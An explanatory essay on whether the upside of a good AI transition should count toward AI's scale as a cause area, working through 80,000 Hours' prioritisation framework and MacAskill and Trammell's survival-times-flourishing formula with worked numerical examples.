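# Should the benefits of a good AI transition count towards the scale of AI as a cause?

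## What the scale of a problem means

People who want to do as much good as they can often begin by comparing the world's problems. One thing they compare is scale, which is how much better the world would be if a problem were solved. Many of them now rank artificial intelligence (AI) at or near the top. They expect AI systems to match or outdo people at most intellectual work, possibly within a decade, and they call the period when such systems arrive and change the world the "AI transition". The transition could bring new medicines and great wealth, but it could also end in permanent disaster. Most estimates of AI's scale as a problem count only the possible disaster, and some people now doubt that they should.

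Two people can both call AI the largest problem in the world but measure its scale differently. One fears that advanced AI will kill everyone or leave humanity with no say over its own future, and she counts only the loss that good work could avert. The other shares her fear, but he also thinks that even if humanity comes through safely, the future may fall far short of what it could have been, and that people working now may be able to improve it. He adds that improvement to his total.

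Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) writes for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, she calls AI a pressing problem mostly because it could lead to human extinction or an equally permanent disempowerment. She also expects AI to bring medical breakthroughs and help with the climate crisis, and she describes the work as both addressing the risks and, more broadly, making the future of AI go well. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, accepts the danger but argues that making good futures better deserves roughly the same priority as avoiding catastrophe.

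Some of the disagreement is factual, about how good the future will be if humanity survives. The rest is about what each person means by the problem.

### The three factors

The usual tool for these comparisons is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, created it, and 80,000 Hours developed it with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* the factors go by the names scale, solvability and neglectedness, and they multiply together to give the quantity people actually want, the good that one extra unit of resources does:

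good done / extra unit of resources = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra unit of resources)

The intermediate terms cancel. Scale is the first bracket on the right. Solvability is the share of the problem that doubling the direct effort on it could be expected to solve. Neglectedness depends on how much effort the problem already gets. One more worker adds 1% to a field of a hundred people but only 0.001% to a field of a hundred thousand.

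A problem can be large and still be a poor choice to work on. Ageing accounts for almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and few institutes try to prevent its causes, but many scientists think this would be very hard to do, which counts heavily against working on it now. Similarly, counting the benefits of a good AI transition would increase the scale of AI as a cause without showing that anyone can bring those benefits about.

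Scale matters because an effort often solves a proportion of a problem, and solving even a large proportion of a tiny problem does little good. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* cites the physicist David MacKay's estimate that if Britons never left a phone charger plugged in again, they would save at most 0.01% of their energy use. The guide breaks scale into how many people a problem affects, how strongly, and for how long. For AI, duration matters most, since the effects could last as long as civilisation does.

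### Points for scale

80,000 Hours scores a problem's scale by asking how much better the world would become if people solved it. The scores are logarithmic, with every two extra points meaning ten times as much good. Adding the scores for the three factors is therefore equivalent to multiplying the factors themselves.

| Points | Cut in extinction risk, or increase in the expected value of the future | Extra world output per year | Years of healthy life saved per year | Example |
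|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | | | Eliminating the risk of nuclear war and pandemics |
| 14 | 1% | $100 trillion | 1 billion | Eliminating extreme poverty |
| 12 | 0.1% | $10 trillion | 100 million | Curing cancer |
| 10 | 0.01% | $1 trillion | 10 million | Raising aid by a third and spending it on cash transfers |

Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of saving a thousand lives has the same expected value as saving a hundred for certain. A risk-averse person, who gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would, may not think the two equally good. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this but treats expected value as a good approximation.

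The heading of the second column already covers the upside. A project that made the future 10% better in expectation without changing the risk of extinction would earn 16 points, the same as a project that cut the risk by ten percentage points. This is not a recent addition, as 80,000 Hours dates the article, by Robert Wiblin, to April 2016 and its last update to October 2019, with most of the text coming from 2017. The organisation now cautions that its choice of yardsticks is not fully up to date.

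The two halves of that heading differ in how high they can score. For a change of size r, written as a fraction, the score is 18 + 2 log₁₀ r. A cut in extinction risk can't be larger than the whole risk, so it can never score above 18, even if extinction was certain beforehand. An increase in expected value has no such limit. If the future that people now expect is a small fraction of what they could achieve, its value could double, which scores 18, or rise by ten times its present amount, which scores 20. The rubric's wording covers such gains, but its rows stop at 16 and are better suited to thinking about risk.

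80,000 Hours emphasises the risk of catastrophe because nobody can measure the long-run value of the future directly. It looks for measures that should track that value, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that the most important one is whether an action raises or lowers the risk of civilisation ending. This risk is a proxy for the value of the future, so it doesn't capture work that greatly improves the future without changing the risk.

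Economic gains count for less. An AI boom that added $100 trillion a year to world output, nearly as much as the world now produces, would score 14 points. But 80,000 Hours tells its readers to use only the column in which a problem has its largest effect. According to Qureshi, the median respondent to a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gave at least a 5% probability to extinction or a comparable disaster from AI. Removing a 5% risk would score about 15.4 points, so for anyone who accepts that figure, the boom adds nothing to the score unless it also changes the long-run future.

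### Three problems under one name

80,000 Hours warns that a problem can look more or less pressing depending on how someone defines it. Combating malaria looks better than improving global health, because malaria is an especially promising part of global health, and someone with a motive could exploit this. "AI" is far vaguer than "malaria", and 80,000 Hours has changed how it uses the label. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that the organisation had ranked "risks from artificial intelligence" first since 2016, but that its article on the subject mainly concerned AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. 80,000 Hours then widened its coverage, in line with a new strategy of helping the transition to advanced AI go well, so at least three problems now go by the same name.

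Preventing AI catastrophe is the narrowest problem. Solving it would reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI to zero and leave everything else on the default path, which is the course people expect events to take without the extra work. The gain is the probability removed multiplied by the value of the future that would then follow, even if that future would be mediocre.

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys all or nearly all of the future's potential value, whether or not humanity goes extinct. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) gives the example of a nuclear war after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. She also notes that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe if successors with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling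 take our place.

Writers define existential catastrophe differently, which affects what counts as upside. Bostrom's definition includes the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, prefer to define it as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. If a world government with AI surveillance locked in a future worth 40% of what people could otherwise have expected, 60% of the expected value would be lost. That would presumably be a catastrophe on their definition, but not on a stricter one that requires the loss of nearly all value. Work to prevent such a regime would be equally valuable either way, but it would count as averting disaster on their definition and as improving a surviving future on the stricter one.

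Cotton-Barratt and Ord also have a term for the upside, "existential eucatastrophe", meaning an event after which there is much more expected value than before. Their examples include the origin of life and the escape from a totalitarian regime that had seemed permanent. They observe that Bostrom's definition takes the most optimistic potential as its point of comparison, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe would itself be a catastrophe. Anyone who reads "catastrophe" that broadly has already been counting the upside, perhaps without noticing. Someone who measures only averted loss and someone who adds a better future could therefore be describing the same total in different ways.

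Making the AI transition go well is a larger problem that includes the narrower one of preventing catastrophe. Solving it would remove that risk and also make the futures in which humanity survives near-best, meaning among the best that could feasibly come about. Its scale is the difference in value between the default path and that result. MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as the chance of surviving multiplied by the value of the future if we do. On his illustrative figures, making surviving futures near-best would be worth 36 times as much as eliminating the risk of catastrophe. A factor of 36 comes to 3.1 points on the rubric. 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when total scores differ by 4 or more, and regards a difference of 3 or less as closer to a tie. Even on MacAskill's figures, a modest disadvantage in solvability could cancel the difference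 in scale.

It is also harder to say what "solved" means when the problem includes missing out on the benefits of a good transition. Preventing a catastrophe is easy to picture, but MacAskill himself thinks that people today know next to nothing about what the best achievable futures would be like. The 80,000 Hours framework offers a way round this because it lets people estimate the good done by solving 10% of a problem, provided they treat the other factors consistently. A sceptic who thinks a near-best future is out of reach can still estimate the value of closing a tenth of the gap.

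Obtaining AI's benefits soon is a different kind of problem. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd expects an AI-driven boom in technology to make cheap green energy, substitutes for factory-farmed meat and new treatments for disease much easier to produce. If those things are coming anyway, the only remaining problem is the wait. Solving it would bring them forward to the earliest feasible date, and its scale is the value of the time saved. Speeding up the benefits can also conflict with preventing catastrophe. A year of extra safety research before deploying a powerful system might lower the risk, but it would also delay the medicines by a year.

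The choice of definition affects neglectedness as well as scale, and 80,000 Hours insists that people use the same definition for both. Qureshi estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important risks from AI. By headcount, preventing AI catastrophe therefore scores between 4 and 6 points for neglectedness, where a higher score means the problem is more neglected. Obtaining AI's benefits soon scores 0, because the direct effort includes the AI companies' own work, and Todd puts investment in more powerful AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The difference between the two scores corresponds to a factor of between a hundred and a thousand. Someone who combines the scale of all AI's potential benefits with the small number of safety workers is mixing two different problems, and makes the result look at least a hundred times more pressing than it should.

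### Whose good counts

Even once we have defined the problem, its scale depends on whose lives we count. An impersonal view counts the good lives of people who might never exist. The best-known version is totalism. As Greaves explains, it holds that the value of a state of affairs is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. A person-affecting view holds that the only effects that matter are those on people who exist or who will exist whatever we do.

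Todd illustrates the difference with two nuclear wars. The first kills 99% of people and civilisation recovers, while the second kills everyone. If we count only people alive today, the second war is about 1% worse. If we also count future generations, it is vastly worse, because none of them would ever exist. Risks from AI are large on either view. Todd calculates that taking 1% off the chance of an event that kills everyone is equivalent to saving about 80 million people alive today. 80,000 Hours, which ranks AI risk first on its list of problems, thinks AI would plausibly remain among the top issues for someone who cared about neither future generations nor animals, if they expected transformative AI by about 2030.

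The size of the upside depends much more on whether we take a person-affecting view. Most of the value in a far better long-run future would go to people whose existence depends on what happens now, and on a person-affecting view their good lives add little or nothing to the scale of AI. Earlier cures for disease would still count, since living patients would receive them. A person-affecting view can therefore shrink the gain MacAskill has in mind while treating delay as a greater harm.

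Whether the two people at the start really disagree depends on questions that no definition can settle. How good would the future be by default if humanity survived, and how much could anyone improve it? Would improvements made now last, or would later generations have made them anyway? How much of AI's potential benefits would arrive without any steering work, meaning work to prevent catastrophe or to improve the futures in which humanity survives? The harm from delay may seem trivial to someone who counts all future people and very large to someone who counts only those alive today. Someone who dislikes gambles, or who thinks harms matter more than benefits, may not accept a greater chance of disaster in exchange for a better utopia. Even after accounting for all this, the same projects may rank highest.

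## Survival probability multiplied by the value of surviving futures

MacAskill's factor of 36 comes from a formula that he and the economist Philip Trammell derive in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a paper from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. S, for surviving, is the probability that no existential catastrophe happens this century. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a fraction of the best it could feasibly achieve. The expected value of the future is then roughly S × F.

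Someone who measures AI's scale only by the disaster it might cause considers S, the probability of survival, but ignores F, the value of surviving futures. How much this leaves out depends on the sizes of S and F, and on some assumptions behind the formula.

### Deriving the formula

Forethought measures value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe, with extinction scoring 0 and the best feasible future scoring 1. An action's expected value comes from its effects between now and 2100 and its effects afterwards. Longtermists think the far future matters most in our most important choices, because almost all the value at stake lies there, so they can set aside the effects before 2100. Someone with a person-affecting view may reject this step, and for them the formula omits much of what matters.

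The value of the future after 2100 depends on whether humanity survives this century:

expected value = (chance of surviving × value if humanity survives) + (chance of not surviving × value if it doesn't)

Here "not surviving" means that something has locked in a worthless future by 2100, so the second bracket is zero.

Forethought treats a civilisation that survives this century but fails in a later one as worth approximately nothing, because nearly all the value lies far in the future. This is a rough approximation, since Forethought is considering a period of about a billion years, and a civilisation that did well for half of it would have achieved a great deal. On this approximation, the expected value of the future is the chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the later ones, multiplied by the value of a future in which civilisation does both.

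Forethought then assumes that nobody today can affect survival in later centuries. A one-in-two chance of lasting that long would halve the value of every project without changing their ranking, so the term for later survival can be dropped. In a footnote to MacAskill's collected essays, *Better Futures* (2025), he and Trammell concede that the assumption isn't strictly true. They think relaxing it would strengthen their case, because work on survival in the distant future would look more like work on F than like work on this century's dangers.

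The word "worthless" still causes a difficulty, because the future would probably not be worth exactly zero if an AI with goals of its own took over. Read literally, preventing the takeover would count as improving a future in which humanity survives, and almost everything that longtermists now do would fall under F. Forethought avoids this by counting as a failure anything that essentially guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero. It assigns a value of 1, the "best feasible future", to the 99.99th percentile of the futures a person thinks might happen. A future could be worth more than 1, but she would put the chance of that at one in ten thousand.

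The last assumption is that F is positive. If the future would be bad on balance, for example because it contained vast numbers of suffering digital minds, raising the chance of survival would do harm. With F at −0.1 and S at 0.8, removing all risk of catastrophe would lower the expected value of the future by 0.02.

### A worked example

MacAskill's illustrative figures are S = 0.8 and F = 0.1. On these figures, humanity survives in eighty of a hundred equally likely futures, and those eighty achieve on average a tenth of what they could. The other twenty end in catastrophe and are worth nothing. The hundred futures together are worth as much as eight best feasible futures, so the expected value of the future is 0.08 of the best feasible one.

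Preventing every catastrophe would turn the twenty lost futures into ordinary ones worth a tenth each, adding 0.02. Raising the eighty surviving futures to full value would add 0.72, 36 times as much. As MacAskill points out, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk. Doing both in full would add 0.18 more than the sum of the two separate gains, because the twenty lost futures reach full value only if they are both saved and improved.

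Now suppose that surviving futures go well by default, with F at 0.9 and S unchanged.

| | S = 0.8, F = 0.1 | S = 0.8, F = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the future now | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Gain from removing all catastrophe risk | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Gain from raising F to 1 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Further gain that needs both | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Survival now has the greater scale, by a factor of 2.25. The chance of catastrophe is 20% in both columns, but removing it is worth nine times as much in the second because the surviving futures are better. So even someone who counts only averted disaster needs an estimate of F, because how bad a catastrophe would be depends on the value of what it would destroy.

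Each kind of work also makes the other more valuable, because part of the gain requires both. In the first column, removing the risk would add 0.20 instead of 0.02 if other people had already raised F to 1.

MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), have a way of dividing an action's effect exactly between the two factors. In the notation used here it reads:

overall impact = (new S − old S) × old F + new S × (new F − old F)

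They call the first product the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. In the running example, solving both problems would have an existential impact of 0.02 and a trajectory impact of 0.90, which includes the 0.18 that comes from the two gains combined. Counting that 0.18 as trajectory impact is a bookkeeping choice, since multiplying the gain in survival by the new F would instead give 0.20 and 0.72. The choice hardly matters for small projects, because a gain of one percentage point in each factor adds 0.001 through S, 0.008 through F and 0.0001 through the combination.

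MacAskill and Assadi use the split to criticise Bostrom's Maxipok rule of thumb, which recommends maximising the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. They imagine a 1% chance that terrorists will use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone this century. A strong world government would cut the risk to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. Existential impact is then 1% of the value of a surviving future and trajectory impact is −5%, so Maxipok recommends the world government even though it makes things worse by 4%.

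Maxipok would still be a good guide if futures fell into two clusters, one worth nearly nothing and one worth a great deal, and no action could lead to a future outside them. F would then be close to its ceiling whatever anyone did, and only S could be improved. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that futures divide so neatly, partly because different groups may divide the resources of space, and some may use their share well and others badly.

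### What counts as an equal improvement

The factor of 36 compares equal shares of two problems, and other comparisons give very different answers. In the running example, adding one percentage point to S gains 0.001, while adding one point to F gains 0.008, only eight times as much. Forethought reports both measures for three pairs of estimates it finds reasonable, and the tables below add the running example. Their last row of proportional gains is a recalculation, for reasons explained below.

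Gains from an absolute change of one percentage point:

| S | F | Ratio | Gain from raising S | Gain from raising F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.005 | 0.0065 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.0005 | 0.0095 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

Gains from closing 1% of the gap between each factor and its ceiling:

| S | F | Ratio | Gain from cutting the risk | Gain from cutting the shortfall |
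|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.00175 | 0.00325 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 36 | 0.0002 | 0.0072 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 361 | 0.000025 | 0.009025 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9,801 | 0.000001 | 0.009801 |

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* gives the last pair of gains as 0.0001 and 0.9801, and so does the copy posted in April 2026 on the EA Forum, a discussion site. Both figures are a hundred times too large because they are the gains from solving each problem completely, not from solving 1% of it. When S is 0.99, the risk is 0.01, and 1% of that is 0.0001. Multiplying by F, which is 0.01, gives a gain of 0.000001. The ratio of 9,801 is still correct because both figures are too large by the same factor.

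The two measures differ because only the proportional one accounts for the room left for improvement. For an absolute change, the ratio is S / F. The proportional measure multiplies this by (1 − F) / (1 − S), which is F's distance from its ceiling divided by S's. In the last row both fractions equal 99, so the proportional ratio is 99 × 99 = 9,801. The closer S is to 1 and F is to 0, the more the two measures differ. Both give the same ranking, though, because F has the greater scale on either measure whenever it is lower than S.

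Equal proportional increases in S and F always add the same expected value. Raising S by a tenth, from 0.8 to 0.88, increases the expected value of the future by a tenth, and so does raising F from 0.1 to 0.11. But S can rise by only a quarter before it reaches 1, while F could rise tenfold.

Forethought prefers the proportional measure, which fits the definition of scale as the value of solving a fixed share of a problem. This is fair as long as people judge solvability in the same units. Closing 1% of the gap in F raises F by 0.9 percentage points, while removing 1% of the risk raises S by only 0.2. If the larger step takes 4.5 times the effort, accounting for solvability reduces the ratio of 36 to 8, the ratio for equal percentage-point gains.

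From a range of 1.9 to 9,801, Forethought puts the scale of F's problem at around 100 times that of survival. MacAskill adds that the expected ratio may be higher than a person's median estimate if she gives some weight to the extreme cases. But averaging ratios is a poor way to handle uncertainty here. If somebody thinks Forethought's three pairs are equally likely, and a best feasible future is worth the same under each, the average of the three ratios is about 3,400. An expected-value calculation averages the gains first and then compares them. Solving survival completely would gain 0.175, 0.0025 or 0.0001 in the three cases, and solving F's problem would gain 0.325, 0.9025 or 0.9801. On average, the second gain is about 12 times the first. Most of the expected value of survival work comes from the case in which the danger is high and the future is good, and an average of ratios gives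 that case almost no weight.

### The worlds that need rescuing

The formula assumes that a rescued future is as valuable as the average surviving one. Trammell questioned this in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018). Human violence may decline until it disappears, or people may always have an impulse towards war. An asteroid is equally likely to strike in either case, so deflecting one saves an average world. Nuclear war is more likely if people remain violent, so preventing one disproportionately saves violent worlds. Trammell observed that if the future of a violent humanity would be bad enough, a war that ended humanity would prevent a worse outcome.

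Forethought gives a numerical example. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and would achieve 19% of the value of a best feasible future. A badly run world has a 38% risk and would achieve 1%. The average risk is 20% and the average value is 10%, as in the running example. Suppose someone then prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Because catastrophe is nineteen times as likely in a badly run world, there is a 95% chance that the world she saved is badly run. The expected value of its future is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what the 10% average suggested.

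The numbers support Forethought's argument slightly more strongly than Forethought claims. F is the value of the future given survival, and well-run worlds survive more often, so they make up about 61% of surviving worlds. That puts F at about 12%, and the fall to 1.9% is more than sixfold. The expected value of the future is 0.096, whereas multiplying the average survival probability of 80% by the average value of 10% gives only 0.08. Removing all risk would add 0.0038, compared with the 0.02 that the averages imply. Raising every surviving future to full value would add about 0.70, about 185 times as much as removing all risk.

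The result depends heavily on the gap between the two kinds of world. If a badly run world achieved 8% and a well-run one 12%, with the same risks as before, a rescued future would be worth 8.2% on average, and the discount would be about a fifth instead of four fifths. Forethought gives no evidence about how much the value of futures varies with the competence of the societies that produce them.

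We may also learn less from a rescue than the example suggests. Readers of Trammell's essay objected that many catastrophes would be accidents, and that we would learn little about how people will behave in the long run from someone nearly starting a nuclear war, because behaviour depends on circumstances. Trammell conceded that much of the effort to prevent nuclear war also reduces accidents, so in practice it might not differ much from deflecting asteroids.

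For AI, the correlation could even run the other way, as Forethought acknowledges. Nobody knows how much capability the best possible algorithms could get from a given amount of computation. If they could get a great deal, AI systems will become dangerous faster, which raises the risk of a takeover, but a good civilisation could also produce more value from each unit of computation. Rescued worlds would then be unusually valuable. Suppose an efficient world has a 30% risk and a future worth 0.15, while an inefficient one has a 10% risk and a future worth 0.05. If the two are equally likely, three quarters of rescues happen in the efficient world, and a rescued future is worth 0.125 on average, compared with an average of 0.10 across the two worlds.

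This example works only if the benchmark for value stays fixed. More efficient algorithms would also raise the value of the best feasible future, so Forethought sets the benchmark at what a person thought that value was before learning about the rescue. It finds the argument about badly run worlds stronger than the algorithmic one, because the correlations behind the algorithmic case are unclear, but calls the matter debatable. Either way, a rescue from takeover might be better evidence of how hard AI is to control than of the quality of the society that managed the rescue.

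### Work that changes both factors

S and F can also be linked because both depend on something people can influence. In the discussion below MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), one reader gave the example of competition. Rivalry between companies, scientists and countries has driven much of human progress, and it also drives the risk from AI. A world under one all-powerful authority might be more likely to survive but less likely to flourish. If so, dangerous worlds don't always have the worst prospects, and making the world safer by ending competition has a downside that is easy to miss. Another participant agreed that competition had driven progress in the past but doubted how far this would hold in the future. They also weren't sure that today's competitive world is so good, given how it treats animals and handles existential risk.

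The formula gives how far a safety policy can lower F before the loss cancels the gain in survival. If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, a policy that raises S to 0.81 breaks even if it lowers F to about 0.099. If F is 0.9, the policy breaks even if it lowers F to about 0.889. The lower F is, the smaller the absolute drop that cancels a gain in survival. People who expect surviving futures to have low value therefore have particular reason to check how a safety measure would affect that value.

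Other work would raise both the probability of survival and the value of surviving futures. Better collective decision-making, for example, could help governments notice a danger in time and choose well afterwards. Its value includes both products in MacAskill and Assadi's split, so it doesn't need to be classified as work on either survival or flourishing.

### When survival is unlikely

MacAskill's case depends on S being fairly high. He cites estimates of the chance of human extinction this century of about 4% from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and 1% from a survey of forecasters with strong records. Both figures cover only extinction, but S must also account for takeovers that leave people alive in a nearly worthless future. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16% fits S better because it covers existential catastrophe in general. MacAskill concedes that his argument fails for people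 who think catastrophe is very likely. For example, if S is 0.05 and F is 0.1, ensuring survival has about twice the scale of improving the futures in which we survive.

People disagree about the size of the risk. Someone who works full-time on AI alignment argued in reply to MacAskill that nobody who studies the problem closely can put the risk below 10%. Another person answered that pessimists are more likely to enter the field and publish their opinions, so pessimism among those who study the problem is weak evidence that the risk is high.

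A low S also makes F harder to estimate, because F describes only the worlds that survive, and those worlds are unusual if most don't. The LessWrong post *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* gives the example of someone who expects AI to cause extinction if governments behave as sensibly as usual. Humanity might then survive because governments were unexpectedly wise and heeded early warnings, or because they were unexpectedly foolish and started a nuclear war that halted AI development. Moving power from AI companies to governments would probably improve the future in the first case and worsen it in the second. Whatever upheaval saved the world might also undo earlier improvements.

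Surviving worlds need not be so strange. If survival depended on one lucky training run, they would look like the ordinary world apart from that luck. But someone who expects catastrophe can't estimate F, the value of surviving futures, from what she expects to happen by default, because hardly anyone survives in that case.

The formula also becomes less accurate. Suppose S is 0.01 and F is 0.05, so S × F is 0.0005. Forethought counts a future worth just under 0.001 as a failure and rounds it to zero. If all the failed futures were worth that much, together they would contribute almost 0.001, almost twice as much as the surviving futures.

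### Where a catastrophe ends and a poor future begins

The threshold of 0.1 percentage points also matters because it determines which futures count as surviving. Suppose that humanity goes extinct in twenty of the hundred futures and achieves a best feasible future in eight. In the other seventy-two, people have by 2100 locked in a dull, permanent world order worth 0.002. Forethought's definition counts those seventy-two as surviving, so S is 0.8, F is about 0.10, and the problem of low F has about 35 times the scale of the survival problem.

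If the dull world order is instead worth 0.0005, all seventy-two futures fall below the threshold and count as existential catastrophes. S drops to 0.08 and F rises to 1. Preventing catastrophe would now gain 0.92, and improving surviving futures would gain nothing. This tiny change in value reverses the comparison, even though the expected value of the future is still about 0.08 and the most useful work is the same.

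Uncertainty about permanence also makes survival hard to define. Greaves notes that someone living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain whether it would last. Suppose the regime has a 90% chance of lasting forever and making the future worthless, and a 10% chance of collapsing and leaving an ordinary future worth 0.1. The expected value of the future is then 0.01. Humanity has still survived on Forethought's definition, because a worthless future isn't guaranteed, but many people would call such a takeover an existential catastrophe.

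MacAskill and Trammell admit that their dividing line gives odd results. Some AI takeovers and human coups count as failures to survive, while others only lower F. Futures with astronomical amounts of suffering also count as lowering F, because their value is far below zero rather than close to it. They considered dividing futures by whether humans are in control, but found that boundary blurry. They also think a future outside human control could have considerable value, and that some people should work to increase that value.

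Potential successors to humanity also complicate the zero point. If humanity disappeared, another species on Earth might eventually build a civilisation, so some human extinctions would be less than total failures. Forethought thinks such a species more likely than not, and puts the chance that aliens would settle our corner of the cosmos in our absence at about even. The possibility of alien settlement lowers F. Suppose F would be 0.1 without aliens, and that aliens would in expectation use half of the resources humanity would have used, and use them equally well. If humans and aliens split the resources evenly wherever they met, part of what humanity achieved would only replace what aliens would have achieved anyway. That part is the same size in an average future as in the best one, so subtracting it from both lowers F to about 0.077.

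Taking aliens into account can also make an AI takeover count as survival. If a worthless AI spread through space and displaced aliens who would have used the resources well, Earth's life would have made the universe much worse. The value of that future would be well below zero and outside the 0.1-point band, so it would count as survival. Forethought rejects this reading because it would settle the argument in favour of F merely by relabelling work against AI takeover as work on F. For comparisons with such a takeover, it instead sets the zero point at the value of a future in which a worthless AI spreads.

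## How good the surviving futures are likely to be

Nobody can measure F, the value of surviving futures as a fraction of the best feasible one. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill says he used to put F below 1%, moved closer to 10% after meeting some of the essay's arguments, and came down to between 5% and 10% after working through them. If S is 0.8, raising every surviving future to full value would be worth 396 times as much as removing all risk of catastrophe when F is 1%, 76 times as much when F is 5%, and 36 times as much when F is 10%. The two would also be worth the same at that value of S if F were 80%.

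The claim that F is low is bold because of how Forethought measures value. A future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that very few surviving futures would be worth more than that if nobody made a serious effort to find out what is best and bring it about.

### Is a good future a narrow target?

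The natural reply is that abundance will be enough to make the future go well. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives and can do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. If AI makes everyone rich and people then drift towards something like this, many of us would say that humanity had achieved most of what it could.

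Suppose we could choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the longer essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their intuitions strongly favour the guaranteed utopia. On a scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1, anyone who shares those intuitions must value the common-sense utopia at more than 0.1. Anyone who would still choose it if the gamble's odds were 50-50 must value it at more than 0.5.

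They conclude that the intuition is mistaken, partly because a society can go badly wrong without its members noticing. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that practised some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. Today people keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery, which may cancel most or all of the gains in human welfare.

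Future societies will face choices that are harder to get right. If people own digital minds as they now own software, those minds may live far worse lives than they could. If digital minds can vote, they may soon outnumber human voters and control everything, which would be a disaster if human values matter in some special way. A small population of very happy people would miss almost all the available value if we should add up everyone's welfare, but it could be ideal on other theories of population ethics. Material wealth doesn't settle these questions, and often no option is safe on every reasonable moral view.

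Impatience shows how large a mistake could be. Suppose that in 2100 people can make the next year better, but doing so would make every year for a million years from 2300 onwards worse by half as much. Someone who counts each year 2% less than the one before would accept, because the discounted losses add up to less than half the gain. Without the discount, the losses are about half a million times the gain. The example adapts a footnote in MacAskill's collected essays, where the losses begin in 2250. That is slightly too early for a 2% discount, because the discounted losses would still outweigh the gain.

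Moorhouse and MacAskill also try to explain why a great future seems close. People tend to think that one more success would make their lives nearly ideal, then raise their standards when it comes. We may be making the same error about utopia. This is weak evidence, though, because a change in standards doesn't show whether the earlier or later judgement was right.

### How separate flaws multiply

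If the value of a future is the product of separate factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1, a single flaw can ruin it. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average score of 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person whose life goes well in every way except that she has severe depression. Her wellbeing may be closer to a typical person's than to that of someone for whom everything goes well.

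Suppose each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average future is worth 0.5^5, or about 0.03. F is that figure divided by the value of the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future by the 99.99th percentile of outcomes, which is about 0.64, but here they use the 99.9th, which is 0.48. The table uses the 99.99th.

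| Number of factors | Average future | Best feasible future | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.009 |

With five factors, only about one future in 160 achieves even half the value of the best feasible one.

The model gives an F of 5%, the lower end of MacAskill's range, only because it uses five factors, and nobody has a principled way to count them. With three factors, F would be 14%. A critic argues in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, an EA Forum post, that with hundreds of factors the average future could be something like 10²⁰ times less valuable than a near-best one, and work on F would then be the better choice however hard it was.

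The independence assumption also matters. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably handle population and inequality better too. If all five factors always had the same score, the average future would be worth a sixth, and F would be about 17%. If no factor could fall below a half, the average future would be worth 0.24, even if the factors were independent. Multiplying the factors shows how good societies could still miss most of the value, but the size of F depends on assumptions about the scores.

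### Whether value keeps rising with resources

On some moral views, a future can fall short just by being small. If value is linear in resources, twice the matter and energy, used equally well, produces twice the value. Total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of welfare, hold such a view. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that we could affect 20 billion galaxies, so on such a view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

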